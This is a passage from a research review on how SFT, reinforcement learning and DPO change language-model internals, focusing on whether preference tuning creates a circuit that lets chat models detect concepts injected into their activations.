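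That conclusion has limits. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", which would miss second thoughts that a base model might express in other words. Random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, although much less than the direction did, so this model may backtrack easily when disturbed. The direction is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, which suggests it is one of several signals involved. Ward and colleagues also tested only one distilled model, so their result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning gives existing representations new effects.

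### Features and heads after SFT and reinforcement learning

Other comparisons also find differences between training methods. For example, activation intensity rises after online reinforcement learning but not consistently after DPO, and refusal directions change when SFT includes written reasoning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* looks for such differences in individual features. It trained two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, each once with SFT and once with GRPO, then used crosscoders to compare the resulting models.

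Most latents were shared after both SFT and GRPO, but SFT produced many more that were specific to the tuned model. Many of the 50 most specific latents in an early SFT checkpoint were still in the top 50 later, while under GRPO the top 50 changed almost completely between checkpoints until near the end of training. The paper concludes that SFT quickly builds specialised features and that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts existing ones.

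The results show both reuse and change, but the contrast between the methods is less certain because SFT and GRPO had only the training problems in common. SFT used full solutions written by a larger model, while GRPO used the model's own attempts, and the SFT learning rate was 50 times higher. The crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, and the paper doesn't report a latent-scaling test, so some of the SFT-specific latents may be artefacts.

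The paper also tested whether a few features explain why GRPO training on mathematics improves answers to other kinds of question. It selected questions that only the GRPO model answered correctly and found 50 latents in Qwen3-4B that were more active in the GRPO model on all five question sets. Forcing these latents on in the base model corrected 36% of its wrong answers on a set of science questions. The paper takes this as evidence that the base model had the necessary circuitry but didn't activate it.

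The test needed a control with random latents. Each science question has four options, and the base model had chosen a wrong one every time. A disturbance that made it switch to another option at random would correct a third of its answers, almost as many as the intervention did. Some other results are harder to explain this way, such as the 56% of answers corrected on a different science set in Qwen2.5-7B. The intervention may have worked, but most of the gains in the smaller model are weak evidence that it did.

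In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning for attention heads. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with each method, then searched for the circuit again. The SFT model kept 52% of the original circuit's heads and the reinforcement learning model kept 68%. But the original circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads. Random sets of heads as large as the SFT and reinforcement learning circuits would contain 46% and 51% of the original heads, respectively, so the overlap after SFT is barely above chance.

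This might mean that SFT replaced most of the circuit, or that the search gives unstable results. Searching the starting checkpoint twice would show which is more likely. According to the paper's method section, the reinforcement learning run continued from the SFT model. If so, either reinforcement learning brought back heads that SFT had removed, or the difference comes from the search.

*Thinking Sparks!* makes the strongest claim for new machinery. In its experiments, SFT and distillation steadily added heads to the mathematics circuit, while GRPO added only a few, which came and went during training. In Llama-3.2-1B, though, GRPO also activated many heads later in training. The paper calls heads "emergent" if they appear in the tuned model's circuit but not in the base model's. However, it used different texts to search the two models, so some heads could look new because of the text.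 For the base model, the search looked for heads that favour that model's style of answer over the reasoning model's, and for the reasoning model it did the reverse.

Removing the heads gave mixed results. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing some of the emergent heads lowered the score on a 30-problem competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing such heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. In a different model trained with SFT, removing about ten emergent heads brought scores close to zero, but removing heads chosen for a trivia task had the same effect in the small distilled model. These results show that some of the heads affect performance after training, but not that they perform a computation the base model lacked.

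### Instruction vectors across OLMo 2 checkpoints

OLMo 2's public checkpoints let researchers trace instruction following, a more general skill than solving mathematics problems, through SFT and DPO. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave models an instruction followed by a word, for example "Given an adjective, state its antonym." They saved the residual stream at the instruction's last token, then ran the model again with a filler token in place of the instruction. Patching the saved activations, which they call instruction vectors, into the filler token made the right answer rank higher.

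The base model already had instruction vectors. A simple classifier could identify the task from these vectors with over 98% accuracy in both the base and post-trained checkpoints, even when the researchers reworded the instruction. After post-training, the most effective vectors were in different layers and spread over more of them. In all the checkpoints, patching two layers together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching each one alone. A study that patched only one layer at a time would miss these interactions and could mistake a skill the base model already had for a new one.

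Bigoulaeva and colleagues also argue that the vectors act as circuit selectors. When they traced the paths from the instruction to the answer, different tasks mostly used the same attention heads in early layers and different heads in later ones. They conclude that a base model can form the vectors, but that the vectors can select a circuit only after instruction tuning. If they are right, instruction tuning reuses a representation and changes how the model uses it, much as in the study of backtracking.

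The evidence for reuse is stronger than the evidence for change. The path analysis covers only the 1-billion-parameter models. It records which heads are active without intervening on them, so it doesn't test whether the base model's later layers could respond correctly to a tuned model's instruction vector.

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) made a similar transfer. It took vectors that represent an instruction in post-trained models and added them to the corresponding base models, which could then perform the tasks. In OLMo 2 7B, the vectors became more effective after SFT and again after DPO, but the final reinforcement learning stage had little effect. The base model's later layers can evidently use at least some of the information that tuned models produce. But these vectors come from the end of the prompt, where the model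 may already have chosen what to do, so the transfer could skip the step that Bigoulaeva and colleagues believe instruction tuning adds. Repeating the transfer with vectors from the end of the instruction would test their claim directly.

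## Does preference tuning create the circuit for detecting injected concepts?

One of the best candidates for an installed circuit is the one for detecting injected concepts. Researchers add a vector for a concept such as bread to a model's activations, then ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. Some chat models often answer "Yes" when a concept has been injected and almost never otherwise. The base versions of Gemma 3 27B and OLMo 3.1 32B don't make this distinction, and in OLMo the ability first appears after DPO.

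### How concept injection works

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, developed the experiment at Anthropic. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated it on open models, with Lindsey as a co-author. To make a vector for bread, they run the model on "Tell me about bread", record the residual stream at the last token, and subtract the average activation for 100 unrelated words. They then add the vector at one layer, $L$:

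$$h^{(L)}\leftarrow h^{(L)}+\alpha\,v_c,\qquad v_c=h_c^{(L)}-\bar h_{\text{baseline}}^{(L)}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. In Gemma, they mostly used a strength of 4 at layer 37 of 62.

The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about. A second language model grades the answers. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time.

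The detection rate is the share of trials with an injected concept on which the model's output reports noticing something. The false-positive rate is the same share on control trials, which have no injection. Macar and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first, because a model that answers "Yes" on 40% of both kinds of trial has detected nothing.

Detecting an injection is harder than naming the injected concept. Injecting a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model can name the concept without detecting anything unusual. But bread has no such connection with "Yes", the correct answer when the model is asked whether a concept was injected. To answer correctly, the model has to detect that its internal state doesn't fit the text.

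Models can also detect an injected concept without correctly identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B. When the model detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it named "apple" about 75% of the time.

### Does the injection simply push models towards "Yes"?

Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to answer "Yes" to any question, in which case there is no detection circuit to explain. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found this in Llama 3.1 8B. The shift towards "Yes" was no larger on the detection question than on questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?"

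Testing this objection requires asking other questions while keeping the injection, because a low false-positive rate only describes trials without one. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) did this in *Latent Introspection* with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, injecting concepts only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation and asking about them in the next. When the prompt included a document on how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. The probability changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

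Lederman and Mahowald's controls resemble the detection prompt more closely. At many layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection into another model as often as one into itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. It reported injected thoughts in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some real detection remains at the better settings.

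Macar and colleagues tested whether a single direction that promotes "Yes" could explain their results. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma detects easily, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected both the difference and its negative. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of these two opposite vectors could trigger it. For 23.3% of 1,000 pairs, both did. A push towards "Yes" therefore can't fully explain detection in Gemma, though it may contribute.

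Another sceptical explanation is probability matching. With the bread vector active, the model may predict text about bread and so assign a low probability to the actual prompt. It would then infer from the mismatch that something is wrong. According to Macar and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald found evidence that this explains some but not all of the behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald have since called their earlier analysis of the question about another model incomplete. They now attribute those answers to a prompt-dependent bias towards "Yes", which probably weakens the evidence for probability matching.

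Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel make a different objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). They accept that models detect injections, but ask whether a model represents its own state or merely reacts to something irregular. The answer affects whether "introspection" is the right word, but either kind of circuit could predate preference tuning or be created by it.

### Which part of DPO matters?

The chat version of Gemma 3 27B detected 38% of injections on average across 500 concepts, with no false positives. The base model had a false-positive rate of 42.3% and a detection rate of 39.5% to 41.7% at injection strengths up to 4. According to the prompt, injections occur on half of the trials, so a model that merely predicts a plausible dialogue might answer "Yes" about half the time. The base model read the dialogue as plain text, but this format can't fully explain its false positives, because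 the chat model still had none when it read plain text.

In OLMo, both the base model and the SFT checkpoint had many false positives and couldn't tell trials with an injected concept from trials without one. The DPO checkpoint was the first with a false-positive rate near zero and a moderate detection rate.

To find out why, Macar and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint in several ways on the same 5,000 ordinary preference pairs. They also ran DPO directly on the base model. The KL penalty in the table penalises departures from the starting model's probabilities.

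| Training run | Detection minus false positives (points) | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 | The standard method |
| Another contrastive loss, with a KL penalty | +14.3 | Whether the effect needs DPO's exact loss |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 | Whether it needs the reference model |
| DPO on the base model | +8.4 | Whether SFT has to come first |
| DPO with shuffled labels | +0.6 | Whether the preferences matter |
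| SFT on the chosen answers | −13.5 | Whether good examples are enough |
| SFT on the chosen answers, with a KL penalty | −15.6 | Whether staying close to the starting model is what helps |
| DPO with reversed labels | −21.8 | Whether any consistent preference would do |

The control run with shuffled labels scored about zero, which rules out mere exposure to pairs of answers as the cause. The run with reversed labels shows that the direction of the preference also matters. Both SFT runs on chosen answers failed, which suggests that the model needs the contrast between better and worse answers. The second contrastive loss succeeded, which shows that the effect isn't specific to DPO.

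However, the SFT checkpoint scored −11.5 before any of this training, so DPO improved the score by 25.9 points and the placebo by 12.1. Training without meaningful preferences thus produced nearly half as much improvement as DPO, although only training on real preferences raised the score clearly above zero.

DPO also doesn't guarantee success. With $\beta$ at 0.5 instead of 0.1, which keeps the model closer to its reference, the score was −0.3.

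The subject of the preference pairs mattered surprisingly little. Pairs about code alone gave a score of +8.3, multilingual pairs +14.9, and safety pairs only +3.8. Removing any one subject left a score of at least +8.3. None of these subjects is obviously related to injected thoughts, so if DPO builds a detector, the detector is a by-product. The results would be easier to explain if DPO changed something more general, such as how readily the model answers "Yes".

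### A new detector or a stricter threshold?

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, distinguishes between how well someone can tell two situations apart and how much evidence they need before saying "yes". Suppose a model computes a score for how unusual its state is. The score averages 0 on control trials and 1 on injected ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and the model answers "Yes" when the score exceeds some threshold.

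Strong injections can also make a model's answers incoherent, and Macar and colleagues told their grader to count incoherent answers as no detection. If a quarter of the answers on injected trials were incoherent, the measured detection rate on those trials could not exceed 75%.

| Threshold | "Yes" on control trials | "Yes" on injected trials | After garbling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
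| −1 | 84% | 98% | 73% | −11 points |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 12% | +10 points |

The model separates the two kinds of trial equally well in both rows, and only its threshold has changed. OLMo's score rose from −11.5 at the official SFT checkpoint to +9.8 at the official DPO checkpoint. The invented numbers show that a change of this size doesn't require a new detector, but they aren't evidence that DPO only shifts the threshold.

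Some direct evidence supports a stricter threshold. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed OLMo's activations on one sentence with random noise or with dropout, which sets random entries to zero. They asked the model whether anyone had applied a perturbation. The SFT checkpoint answered "Yes" more often as the disturbance grew. After DPO, the model answered "Yes" less often, and the drop was even larger for questions it couldn't answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. The researchers conclude that DPO made the model less likely to answer "Yes" when uncertain, without making it less sensitive to the disturbance.

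In that experiment, the yes-or-no ability appeared during SFT, one stage earlier than the ability to detect concepts. Fornasiere and colleagues' result makes the SFT checkpoint's negative score harder to interpret as a lack of ability. It doesn't prove that the checkpoint can detect concepts, because the two studies used different disturbances and Fornasiere and colleagues scored a choice between two options instead of a free answer.

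The base model did no better than chance on the yes-or-no question, but when shown two sentences, it identified the disturbed one almost perfectly. For most of the models tested, the study also ruled out the explanation that a disturbed sentence looks less probable, which counts against a version of probability matching.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result. When they added a concept vector or a random direction to one of nine sentences, the OLMo 3 32B base model named the right sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Accuracy fell to 37.7% when they injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, so failure at one setting is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

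Locating a disturbance may be easier than detecting one, because the model can compare the sentences with each other, whereas a yes-or-no answer requires some standard for what its activations are normally like. The information about location also doesn't require a special circuit, since Rubin and colleagues recovered it above chance with a simple classifier even from networks with random weights. The base model's success shows that information about the disturbance reaches its answer, but not that it already has the circuit for yes-or-no detection.

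### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar and colleagues traced the detection circuit in the chat version of Gemma. The MLP in layer 45 mattered most. Replacing its output with the average from control trials lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Patching its output from an injected trial into a control trial noticeably raised detection, which no other component's output did. No single attention head was critical.

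To look inside the MLPs, they used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. They scored each feature in the transcoders by how strongly it pushes the answer towards "Yes":

$$\text{score}_j=a_j\,d_j\cdot(u_{\text{Yes}}-u_{\text{No}})$$

where $a_j$ is the feature's activation, $d_j$ is its output direction, and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the vectors that determine the two words' logits. The 200 features with the most negative scores are the gates. A typical gate is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls when researchers inject a concept in either direction.

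A feature that reads the injected direction by itself can't easily behave this way, because pushing one way would raise its activity and pushing the other way would lower it. Features in earlier layers, the evidence carriers, offer a solution. In a minimal version with injection strength $s$, one carrier responds to each direction and both suppress the gate:

$$e_+=\text{ReLU}(s),\qquad e_-=\text{ReLU}(-s),\qquad g=\text{ReLU}(1-e_+-e_-)$$

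Without an injection, $g$ is 1 and the gate promotes "No". At a strength of 0.6 or −0.6, one carrier has an activation of 0.6 and $g$ falls to 0.4. In Gemma, hundreds of thousands of carriers lower the gate, and different concepts activate different ones. Some respond to specific subjects, such as geology, and others to interjections in informal writing.

Setting the gates back to their control values during an injection turned them on again and lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Patching their injected values into control trials raised detection to at most 25.1%, so turning the gates off is only part of the mechanism. Resetting 441,000 carriers lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, and patching their injected values into control trials produced a detection rate of only about 10.5%. For the highest-ranked gate, resetting all its carriers roughly doubled its activity during injections,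 which confirms that the carriers suppress it.

These results are good evidence that the chat model uses this circuit. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had no measurable effect, so the circuit seems to work by removing a default "No".

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a different mechanism on a related task. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens in three smaller chat models, which had to name the token or answer "none". In each model, a set of 32 attention heads affected whether it reported a position, and one or two later heads affected which position it reported. When the 32 heads and the later heads received signals from different injections, the model reported the later heads' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the 32 heads' position in at most 5%.

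Attention may matter more in this task because the model has to carry information about a position to the end of the prompt. Zou and colleagues also note that transcoders only approximate the original network. Their circuit avoids this problem, but they didn't test it in base models, so their results don't show whether post-training created the heads' roles.

### Is the circuit missing from the base model?

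Macar and colleagues say in their abstract that the circuit is absent from base models, but their comparison of individual gates supports a weaker claim. They report that, in the Gemma base model, the rise and fall in the highest-ranked gate's activity is "substantially weaker" and another gate, in layer 50, lacks the pattern altogether. The weaker pattern could mean that post-training strengthened an existing mechanism.

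The comparison also uses transcoders trained only on the chat model. Using one set of features makes the two models easier to compare, but it biases the comparison towards finding a difference. If the base model computes the same thing with slightly different directions, the chat model's features will respond to it less strongly, and the base model will seem to have a weaker circuit. The study of persona features had the opposite problem, because its dictionary came from the starting model. A fairer comparison would train transcoders on both models and use a test such as latent scaling to check any features that seem unique to the chat model.

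Macar and colleagues also found that patching or replacing individual components had no meaningful effect on detection in the base model. This is little evidence about whether the parts of the circuit exist there, because the base model doesn't distinguish injected from control trials, so these interventions had no detection to disrupt. A component that works only together with others could also have no effect when patched alone.

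Some parts of the circuit seem to come from pretraining. In ordinary web text, the highest-ranked gate responds just before emphatic uses of "no", and many carriers respond to familiar subjects. Post-training may have connected these parts, so that an unusual state suppresses "No".

Even that connection could predate preference tuning. If the base model doesn't lean towards "No" when asked about injected thoughts, its gates may be nearly inactive on that question, so an injection would have little activity to suppress. Training the model to answer "No" by default would activate the gates and make the existing connection's effect visible. Tuning would then have changed what triggers the circuit, which would be consistent with the evidence for a stricter threshold.

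The claim that DPO created the circuit also combines results from two models. Macar and colleagues traced the gates in Gemma but identified the training stage in OLMo. When they applied DPO to the Gemma base model, its score rose from −2.7 to at most +4.6, while the official chat model scored +38.2. Their DPO run reproduced less than a fifth of the difference. Google's post-training may include other stages or data that matter more, and nobody has shown that Gemma's gates come from DPO. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't identify how post-training produces the change.

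### One vector raises detection by 75 points

The chat model can detect far more injections than it normally reports. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector on 400 concepts to make Gemma answer correctly, adding it to the output of one layer's MLP on every trial. They then tested it on 100 other concepts. Adding the vector at layer 29 raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points, without increasing false positives.

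A constant vector contains no information about whether someone will inject a concept, or which one. The rest of the network must distinguish the trials, so the vector probably brings out computations that the chat model already has. With the vector in place, however, the main gate is suppressed and features in later layers matter more, so the vector doesn't seem to work by restoring the usual circuit to full strength.

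Removing Gemma's refusal direction had a similar effect. At an injection strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues suggest that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that this hides some of what they detect. Lindsey had noticed that some older Claude models also did better when trained to avoid refusals, and interpreted this as a difference in how well post-training brings out an existing ability.

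A prompt can have a large effect on detection without any change to the model. In the Qwen experiment, the detection rate was only 0.3% without the explanatory document, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a clear signal for "yes" in the middle layers that faded before the output. The document's effect varies between models, and it lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

These results show that detection depends heavily on how researchers elicit it, but they all come from post-trained models, so they don't show that the ability existed before post-training. They do weaken the behavioural argument that post-training installs the circuit, because if a chat model can fail to report most of the injected concepts it detects, a base model might detect some and report none.

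### An experiment that could decide

OLMo is the best model for testing this, because its intermediate checkpoints are public. Researchers could repeat real and shuffled DPO with several random seeds, but score each model by how much its logit for "Yes" exceeds its logit for "No". They would then calculate how often a random injected trial scores higher than a random control trial. This measure doesn't depend on the threshold, so in the invented example it is 76% for both thresholds. A value of 50% would mean the model can't tell the trials apart. If the SFT checkpoint does nearly as well as the DPO model, DPO mainly changed the threshold.

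Researchers should also try harder to elicit detection before DPO. They could put labelled examples in the prompt and train a constant vector on the base and SFT checkpoints, with some concepts held back for testing. If the vector brought the SFT checkpoint up to the DPO model's level on the new concepts, DPO wouldn't have needed to create the detector. Running the same procedure on the DPO model would provide a positive control.

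To test the circuit itself, researchers would need to find gates in OLMo's DPO model, using transcoders trained on both the SFT and DPO checkpoints. They could then add a constant to the input of the corresponding gates in the SFT checkpoint, so that these are as active without an injection as they are in the DPO model. If injecting a concept then suppresses them, the connection from carriers to gates existed before DPO, and DPO only made the gates active. If it doesn't, researchers could copy the DPO model's weights for the layers between the injection and the gates into the SFT checkpoint. If injections suppress the gates after this transplant, but not after the same transplant from the model trained on shuffled labels, DPO built the connection.
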